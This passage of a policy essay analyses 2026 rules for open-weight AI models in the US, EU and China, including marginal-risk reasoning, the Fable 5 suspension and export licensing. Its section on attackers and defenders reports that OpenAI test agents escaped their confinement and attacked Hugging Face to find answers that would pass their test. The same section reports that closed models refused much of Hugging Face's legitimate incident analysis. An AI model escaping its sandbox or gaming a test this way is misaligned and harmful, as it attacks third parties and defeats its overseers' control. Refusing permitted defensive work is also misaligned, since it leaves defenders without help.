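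A regulator therefore shouldn't use today's lag to decide whether a general restriction would be worthwhile. Today's lag reflects the fact that several companies publish strong models soon after finishing them. A restriction that bound all of them would lengthen T_open, and so increase the harm that each withheld release would have added. A regulator who assumed a four-month lag would greatly underestimate what the restriction would achieve.

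If a country acting alone restricts its own developers while foreign ones continue to publish, T_open stays at about four months however strict its law is. The restriction would still prevent some harm whenever a domestic model was ahead of the foreign ones, but the top row of the table would be a better guide to its value than the bottom row. This argument holds only while foreign developers are close behind. In cyber, it would fail if they could not repeat the jumps of April 2026.

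### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States government forced two closed models out of service and then allowed them back. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

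The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

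The same order could not have taken back published weights. The hosted version was withdrawn within hours of the order. T_closed would be longer than that, because it starts on the day of release and includes the time it takes someone to notice a problem.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a bypass method, presumably for the models' safeguards. It is unclear whether the suspension prevented any harm, but if the alarm was false, the mistake lasted less than three weeks. Officials can reasonably act on weak evidence against a hosted model because they can suspend or restore access later if they were wrong. Before an open release, they have to choose between blocking a model that may be harmless and allowing one that they cannot withdraw.

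The same power also harms users. Customers around the world abruptly lost two models because of an order aimed at only some of those customers. AISI lists dependability among the benefits of open weights, since no provider can change or discontinue a copy that someone else holds. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 might have valued that dependability in June.

### When every release looks small

Critics of marginal risk object that it works like a ratchet. Each model looks acceptable compared with those already available, and its release raises the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10 units of harm a month. If six developers in turn publish models that each add 8, every release passes and monthly harm rises by 48 units, although the regulator would have refused a single model that added 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss decision fit this pattern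 to a small degree, because two rival releases made it easier.

A defender of the marginal risk approach can answer that each of those assessments was correct. Blocking the sixth model would have prevented 8 units of harm, but it would not have undone the first five releases, and it would have denied people any benefits from that model. This is a strong answer for an official deciding on a single application.

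It is much weaker for an official who is writing a rule. In the earlier calculation, a developer that keeps its model hosted while rivals publish in the fourth month prevents 30 units of harm, and a rule that holds everyone back until the 24th month prevents 230. Preventing the other 200 units requires the rivals to hold back too, so an assessment of one developer's release would leave them out.

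One remedy is to change the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow assessors to compare a model with baselines other than the present, including hypothetical ones, such as a world in which the developer offered the model only as a hosted service. A regulator could also compare every new model with what was available on a fixed date, say January 2026. The six releases would then have scored 8, 16, 24 and so on, and the second would already have failed.

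A fixed baseline gets less realistic every year. By 2030, a regulator still comparing new releases with the models of January 2026 might block them because of harm that anyone could do with a dozen other free models. It would be better to calculate the added harm against both the fixed baseline and current models. Comparing a release with current models shows whether blocking it would help, and comparing it with the fixed baseline shows how much harm the whole series of releases since that date has added. When the two figures differ greatly, the regulator should look for a way to restrain several developers at once or spend more on defence.

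Another reply is that harm does not simply add up across releases, because defences improve between them. AISI treats the capability lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before open models can exploit them. If they use that time well, the sixth model in the series might add very little harm. But this depends on defenders staying ahead. The cyber lag AISI measured in 2026 was shorter than in the year before, and the Firefox result suggests that attackers can sometimes act before a finished repair reaches users. Stanford HAI also cautions that a low marginal risk today does not prove it will stay low.

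The most direct remedy is a fixed limit that applies alongside the marginal assessment. The EU's code of practice already has a similar rule for developers that use a "safe reference model" to reduce their testing. The new model must not be more capable than the reference model, so developers can't use this route for a series of small increases in capability. A general limit on open releases could similarly set a level of ability without safeguards that no model may exceed, even if rival models are almost as capable.

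Such a limit has to be in place early. If a series of hosted models together proved too dangerous, governments could order providers to return to earlier versions, much as the United States took Fable 5 out of service in a day. After a series of open releases, the regulator can block the next model, but every earlier one remains available. If a foreign developer has already published a model above the limit, enforcing the limit at home prevents only the added harm from a still stronger domestic model.

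## Weighing the benefits that exemptions protect

A regulator that blocks or delays an open release also gives up whatever good the release would have done. Supporters of lighter rules for open models often list several benefits together, but each one is a reason to lift a different duty. For example, a small team's lack of staff may justify less paperwork, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe enough to skip testing. Some of the reasons also don't apply when a large company develops a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

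| Benefit of openness | What it could justify lifting | Does it hold for a large company's frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can inspect the model | Documents that repeat published information | Partly, because the weights don't show test results |
| Small and unpaid developers can take part | Paperwork and other fixed costs | No |
| Customers have cheaper alternatives | Bans and long waits for approval | Yes, more than for weak models |
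| Customers control their own data and copies | Bans on release or use | Yes, if they have the hardware |
| Countries depend less on foreign providers | Bans on release or use | Yes |
| Defenders can use strong models freely | Bans on release or use | Probably in cybersecurity, doubtful in biology |

### What each benefit could justify

The best argument for the EU's lower-tier exemption is that publishing a model can make some documentation unnecessary. This applies to large developers as well as small ones, but the argument is weaker for very large models because few outsiders have the hardware to check them. A regulator would also need the results of the developer's safety tests, even if the model is published.

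The argument for exempting small developers is that they are less able to afford compliance. If a safety test cost one million dollars, it would add 50% to the spending of a team that trained its model for two million, and 0.2% to that of a company that spent 500 million. Unpaid volunteers may have no budget for it at all. But a small company with a closed model has the same problem, and Google does not have it whatever licence it uses. A regulator that accepts this argument should therefore base the exemption on the developer's revenue or spending rather than the model's licence.

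Small companies also benefit from using the models that large ones publish. On 22 July 2026, more than 200 startups from the Little Tech Association wrote to the Trump administration to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. They argued that losing foreign models could weaken American startups and leave the AI giants with a monopoly. This argument gets stronger as open models improve, because better models put more pressure on the leaders' prices. Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one public ranking of text models at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

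A ban would end this competition. A safety test would only delay it, but the delay still matters. If open models trail closed ones by four months and a regulator takes two months to test each open model, customers get open models that are six months behind, unless closed models wait equally long. Competition is therefore a good reason to make tests quick and give them fixed deadlines, but not to skip them, because a low price doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

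Customers who run a model themselves keep their data in-house, and no provider can change the model or cut them off. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives examples of uses that benefit, such as handling classified or legally privileged material, reproducible research, and work that needs an audit trail for a court. A developer could also meet these needs without releasing the weights publicly. It could deliver them to a hospital under contract, for example, which would keep patient records inside the hospital. But the hospital would then depend on the developer's willingness to deal with it.

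Governments have a similar worry about foreign suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relays a Financial Times report that the British government is assessing what would happen if the country lost access to the leading American models. The temporary American restriction on Fable 5 in June partly prompted the review. A country with its own copy of an equally strong open model would not have had to wait for the restriction to end. A government that plans to depend on such a model also has good reason to test it first.

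### The letter of July 2026

Most of these benefits appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers to lower costs, and they want customers to be free to leave a provider. On safety, they describe a small number of closed models as single points of failure, and they expect a broad community of researchers to find and fix more weaknesses in open ones.

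They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer no longer controls the weights after release, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue that governments should not prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely. They ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for investment in shared data sets and testing tools. They also want legal measures that target unlawful copying of closed models without restricting ordinary distillation.

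The signatories support rigorous evaluation of open models, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That condition suits a hosted service, which the provider can correct after the first harm. With published weights, a regulator that waits for real harm will act after copies have spread. The condition would be reasonable if a dangerous result in a test of a modified model counted as a demonstrated harm, but the signatories don't make clear whether it would.

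Twenty-five companies signed at first, according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories a few days later, and a later version on Microsoft's website has about 270. Many of them sell things that become more valuable when good models are free. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run the models. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for hosting open models. Meta and Mistral have published their own models. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in startups that might otherwise have to pay the leading laboratories.

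Google and OpenAI depend on selling access to closed models, and they signed after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Their signatures are better evidence that they oppose a ban than that they want light rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI has also been warning policymakers about powerful open models and wants a national framework for evaluating new ones quickly.

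### Anthropic's reply and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days after the letter appeared, Dario Amodei wrote in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

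Amodei proposed three measures instead. Two concern China: withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and acting against industrial-scale distillation of American models. The third is mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims its developers intended. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because they threaten it too.

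Tests alone can't settle whether open models are riskier, though he wants them to. Two of his reasons for concern, that developers can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, apply to every open model whatever its test scores. Regulators need tests to find out whether a model is dangerous enough for this loss of control to matter.

Anthropic has a financial interest in how strict the rules are. In its October 2026 share prospectus, it told investors that "substantially all of our revenue" came from its AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Open models already do some of the work that customers could buy from Anthropic. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1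 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. That structure gives its directors more room to put safety before profit, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to serve its own interests, and Sacks's theory is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. After the launch of Kimi K3, he wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In August he added that a testing agency would create long queues and hold the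 United States back against China.

Sacks has financial ties of his own. He and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, claim to have sold large parts of their AI investments, but Gizmodo reports that questions about his position have continued.

According to Kahn, Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. Some of the company's record supports him. The disclosure rules it proposed in July 2025 were for developers with more than 100 million dollars in annual revenue or a billion in annual research and capital spending, PPC Land reports. It also backed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Anthropic would presumably have borne those costs too. Mishcon de Reya considers exemptions for smaller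 developers the right structure but doesn't think AI laboratories alone should set the thresholds.

The capture charge is a good reason to check Anthropic's proposals carefully, but it can't show that they are wrong. Most of the companies in this dispute would profit from the outcome they favour, so a regulator should judge a rule by its effects. If the threshold is well above anything startups and universities build, testing will cost them nothing. A low threshold or a test that takes a year would protect the leading companies, even if everyone who proposed it were sincere. Anthropic could also profit from a test with the same danger limit for every model, even if it is right about the risk, because open developers can't rely on safeguards that users can remove and would find the test harder to pass.

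### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Amodei disagrees with the letter most sharply about who benefits when everyone has a strong model. The signatories expect defenders to benefit, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers will benefit.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case supporting the signatories. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, looking for answers that would help them pass the test. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

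Hugging Face first tried to analyse the record of the attack with closed AI models. This meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials in the record left the company's systems during the analysis.

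This case is strong evidence against a ban. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses that Hugging Face chose a Chinese model only after the American ones had failed, so an American ban on Chinese models could have taken away the tool that worked. The case is weaker evidence that every new frontier model should be open, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for this investigation even though it trailed the best closed models by several months in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

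A closed provider could have solved part of the problem by approving security teams in advance to use a version of its model that refuses fewer requests. Mishcon de Reya favours this kind of tiered access, with accountability for the people who use it. But Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company, and the arrangement would have helped only if it had existed before the attack. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

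The attackers in this case were closed models, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test. Mishcon de Reya points out that neither private weights nor the company's governance prevented the break-in. The break-in is a good reason for stricter rules on how laboratories run their own models, but it doesn't show that open models are safer, since anyone who downloads one can also remove its refusals.

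Closed access has also helped developers uncover misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. If those people had used an open model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen their requests.

Amodei expects biology to favour attackers strongly. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. A vaccine maker might use the same model to design a vaccine, but it would still have to run trials, manufacture doses and distribute them. Amodei's claim about attackers is a forecast, though, and he cites no experiment in which a model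 gave this kind of help.

The signatories could be right about software and Amodei about biology, so a regulator needs separate evidence for each field. In cybersecurity, researchers could have one team attack a realistic network while another defends it, first without an open model and then with one, and measure which side improves more. They would also need to measure how long ordinary organisations take to install fixes, because GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received them.

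Biological trials would have to use harmless organisms, but they could measure how much a modified model helps people with laboratory work. Researchers could then compare the time saved with the time health authorities need to detect and contain an outbreak. Records of real incidents would help in both fields, especially if they included which models attackers used and how often closed models refused legitimate defenders. Such records are hard to collect. When Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in, it did not know which model had been used.

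Amodei wants to answer these questions by testing models before release, but such tests can measure only part of what matters, such as how fast a model writes an attack and not how fast a hospital updates its computers. If the evidence showed that defenders gain more in software and attackers gain more in biology, a regulator could let developers release strong programming models as long as they had kept dangerous biological knowledge out of them.

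### What exemptions encourage developers to do

If the law exempts open-weight models from a duty, some developers may publish their weights to escape it. Suppose a company earns three million dollars a year from a hosted model, before paying five million for the testing and monitoring that the law requires of closed models. Publishing the weights would end its annual loss of two million, even if every customer left. A company that earns three billion a year from its service would have little reason to do the same, because it would risk losing far more income than it saved on testing and monitoring.

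Such an exemption would therefore appeal most to developers that earn little from the model itself. These could include cloud companies and chipmakers, which profit when other people run the model. The exemption would also save developers the most money on the models that need the most testing and monitoring. Those models are likely to be the most dangerous, so the law would encourage the releases that a regulator would most want to examine first.

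The EU avoids the most serious form of this problem by giving open models no exemption in its systemic-risk tier. The exemption in the lower tier saves companies little, so few would give away a valuable model to get it.

An exemption also gives developers a reason to call a restricted licence open. If a law exempted "open" models without defining the term, a company could publish its weights, forbid competitors to use them and still claim relief meant for freely shared work.

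In theory, the EU's detailed licence test prevents developers from falsely claiming the exemption. But developers don't need approval before they rely on the exemption, so officials have to read the licence and any related contracts to find a false claim. Honest small developers may also have to pay a lawyer to tell them whether they qualify, because the list of forbidden terms is long.

Lawmakers could weaken these incentives by tying each form of relief to the reason for it. A developer that had already published its documentation would not have to write it again for customers, whatever licence its model had. A small developer would have lighter duties because of its size. Neither would gain anything by calling its model open, and a large company would still have to test a frontier model before publishing it.

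## Open-weight rules in the United States and China

No law in force in the United States or China appears to require a developer to pass a safety test before publishing a model's weights. American officials and legislators have mostly either applied the same rules to open-weight models as to closed ones or left open-weight models out of their rules. China's commerce ministry has proposed an export rule that would require a developer to get a licence to publish a leading model, though the ministry would grant it automatically. The developer would not need a licence to offer the same model to foreigners as a hosted service.

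### Monitoring instead of restriction

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave open and closed developers the same reporting duties. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, its safety test results, who held the weights and how it protected them. The order did not restrict publishing weights. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and to advise the president.

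The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the department's inquiry, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, because the evidence could neither justify restrictions nor rule them out for the future. It recommended that officials instead collect evidence about open models, judge it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to limit access to weights if a model showed those signs.

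This was reasonable advice about the models of 2024, but a warning sign that appears after a model's weights are published comes too late for that model. CAISI, the American testing institute, published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute four days before Moonshot released the weights. NTIA had asked for this kind of evidence, but no rule allowed American officials to delay the release.

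President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

### California's attempt to cover copies

California's legislature tried to regulate release directly. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model, open or closed, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

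The bill also originally required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible once other people have copies. After open-source developers objected, legislators limited this duty to models and copies that the developer controls, so an open-weight developer would have had to be able to switch off only its own servers.

The bill's rules for altered models were stricter. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars, would have become responsible for the result as a new model. Below either threshold, the altered version would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from creating an unreasonable risk. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for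 versions without safeguards.

For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the European Commission's one-third test would set nearly the same limit as California's figure. But California's bill, unlike the EU's rules, expressly made the original developer responsible for small modifications.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in *Fortune* that no developer can predict every use of its model. The bill's defenders could answer that it required only reasonable care. A developer that had tested its model with the refusals removed, and found nothing dangerous, would have had a good defence if somebody else later removed them. Li's objection is harder to answer for a very capable model, because the developer could foresee the danger but had no lasting way to prevent it. The bill applied the same duties to open and hosted models, but those duties would have stopped some open releases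 while allowing hosted models with the same abilities.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not consider whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting.

### An export licence for closed weights only

The clearest advantage for open weights in American law came from an export control. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for close allies. Published weights needed no licence. The department also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better one.

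Officials judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. They gave up little by exempting open models because, according to Epoch AI, no model, open or closed, had yet crossed 10^26 training operations. If open models had later crossed that threshold, the exemption would have had the odd result that a company needed permission to give a powerful model to one laboratory in India but not to release it to the whole world.

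The department never had to resolve this because it rescinded the rule in May 2025 (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

### State laws that require disclosure

A year after the veto, California adopted a narrower law, SB 53. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report about the model when releasing it. If the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor places extra duties on them. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to modify or copy, so offering the weights for download counts. The plan must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights", so this part of the duty ends when the weights are published, as it does under the EU's code of practice.

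New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, and it does not appear to treat open weights separately either.

These laws treat open and closed models equally, but in practice they still favour open models, because few of the leading ones are large enough to be covered. In October 2026, ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's estimates to put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Moonshot is also well below the revenue threshold. Demand for Kimi K3 had helped push its annual recurring revenue to 300 million dollars, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). SB 53 would therefore not apply to K3 even if Moonshot were based in California.

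### Voluntary testing and the missing open models

In early June 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a programme for testing advanced models before release. MeriTalk reports that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that the programme does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity evaluations.

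The programme covered only closed models when officials previewed it to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework document expressly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models that developers have already released. The White House does not plan to publish the document, so its reasons for leaving out open models are not public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

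Leaving open models out meant the government had no agreed way to examine American open-weight models early, even though early testing matters most for these models. The exclusion did not relieve their developers of any legal duty, because participation was voluntary even for closed developers.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption might help Chinese open-source companies. But those companies had little reason to join a voluntary American programme anyway. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for models like Kimi K3. He said restrictions on using Chinese models were a separate fight, still under negotiation. In 2025, the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted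 liability for breaches.

The exemption soon looked temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding open models later, according to people familiar with the 4 August meeting. On 13 August, PYMNTS relayed a *WIRED* report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The wording Axios described would allow this, because it protects models after release and the tests happen before release.

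The White House does not appear to have announced the change since then. It could have made the change without telling the public, because the framework is secret. Sam Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework's text, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records.

### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would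 look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The agency would have 30 days for its review and could extend it once by another 30. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could go ahead.

Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* mentions a special rule for open weights in the bill. If the bill treats open and closed models alike, developers of open models could not follow some recommendations, such as checking every user's identity. For a dangerous enough model, the only recommendation they could follow might be not to release the weights.

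The time limit also suits hosted models better than open ones. If the NSA needed 70 days to find a serious danger, a hosting company could still add a safeguard ten days after the launch. But the developer of an open model could have published the weights on day 61, and the agency's findings would come too late to change the copies. A longer extension for planned weight releases would reduce this risk, but developers would wait longer.

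Staged releases are another difficulty. A developer could submit a model as a hosted service, follow the recommendations for that service, and publish the weights a month later. Because the model has not changed, the developer could argue that the release is not a substantial modification and needs no second review. The bill's requirement to provide deployment plans would help if the plans had to mention a later weight release, because the NSA could then review both stages together.

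The bill has gone to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump's June order rejected mandatory approval, and he could still veto a bill that requires it.

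Lau and colleagues also describe a revised version of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state AI laws less strict than itself. If it passed in that form, states could still add stricter requirements for open-weight models.

Another bill, apparently the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, advanced in Congress in September. It concerns the market for open models more than their safety. It would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On that description, it would not add or remove duties for American developers of open models.

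### Official encouragement in China

Chinese leaders have encouraged open source more consistently than American ones. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Xi's encouragement as unconditional. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi went on to call for more awareness of risk and for AI that remains secure and controllable.

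Webster's reading fits the rest of the evidence better, since the Chinese government has been promoting openness while working out how to control it. Homeland Security News Wire itself reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

The rules already in force affect hosted services more than downloads. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that only publishes weights can fall outside them, while a company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot has to comply. Open developers get lighter treatment because of the measures' scope, not because of an exemption for openness.

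Two groups of Chinese legal scholars circulated draft AI laws in 2023 and 2024 that would have reduced the legal liability of people who share AI freely as open source. Neither draft has become law.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would persuade the Chinese government to restrict releases, since Chinese platforms verify users' identities and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason. He made this argument in August, and two months later the commerce ministry proposed export bans on AI tools for attacking critical systems.

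### The talks of summer 2026

Before that proposal, the public knew about possible Chinese restrictions only from leaks. TechRepublic cites a Financial Times report that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about stopping foreigners from downloading the weights of China's most advanced models. Foreign customers could still have used those models online. Reuters had separately reported meetings about limiting overseas access, including access to unreleased models. Companies reportedly warned officials that tighter controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign users.

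Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* separates these reports from an unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars. The options under discussion ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Some accounts describe a three-level scheme of filing, security review, and no public release. No official text set out such a scheme, so it is weak evidence of the government's intentions.

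The leaked option would have treated open models far more strictly than closed ones, because a ban on foreign downloads would in practice have ended ordinary public release. Anyone in the world can download a file from a public website, and blocking foreign addresses would fail as soon as one person in China passed on a copy. The ministry's official proposal was much milder.

### The export proposal of October 2026

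On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of proposed export bans and restrictions. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and was open for comment until 15 November. The ban would cover tools for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for restricted technologies, which include the weights and other core technology of leading large models.

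ChinaTalk lists three thresholds for a leading model, any one of which would be enough:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten in public evaluations, which may measure overall performance, special abilities, safety, training efficiency or worldwide use.

The second threshold matters most at present. No Chinese model had crossed the first by 20 October, but Epoch AI's data showed four above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which keeps training compute low. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters and, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. If its developer, Alibaba, had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, the usual estimate would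 be:

6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

Such a model would be far below China's compute threshold but would still need an export licence because of its size. In the EU, the same compute would create a presumption of systemic risk. ChinaTalk warns that the parameter threshold is also easy to avoid, because a developer can design a model with just under two trillion parameters. The top-ten threshold is harder to avoid but much vaguer, because the draft names no official ranking.

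How a company supplies a restricted model to foreigners would determine what permission it needs. MOFCOM's answers to reporters describe the proposed treatment:

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online service, app or other access without a transfer of the weights | No export licence |
| Small version that runs on a user's own device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
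| First open-source release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installation abroad on the developer's own cloud | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Other local installation abroad | Ordinary licence |

The ministry says this arrangement is meant to keep dangerous technology from spreading and to support open-source development. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that automatic licensing would let exports proceed upon registration. If so, the government would learn of a release through the licence, but the licence requirement would rarely stop one.

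An open developer's extra duty compared with a hosted service is therefore small. The larger difference is between publishing weights and selling them privately. A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a leading model on a foreign bank's computers. If it published the weights instead, it would get an automatic licence, and the bank could download the model itself. The export rule would thus encourage some companies to release weights irreversibly rather than deliver them to one known customer. A ministry concerned mainly with loss of control would want the opposite, though one that also wants Chinese models to spread abroad might accept this result.

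The automatic licence might not cover every open release. The ministry describes it in general terms, but licences apply to restricted technology, not banned technology, so a model that could write malicious code well enough to meet the ban's criteria would presumably not qualify. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ministry has not released all the details of its easier procedures. Until it does, a developer can't be sure that it could legally publish a general-purpose model with strong hacking abilities under the rule.

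The licences are still a proposal, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. But the announcement immediately required exporters to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, including in deals begun but not completed. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of an export that needs registration, and warns companies not to treat the proposed easier procedures as exemptions already in force.

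### How Chinese developers have responded

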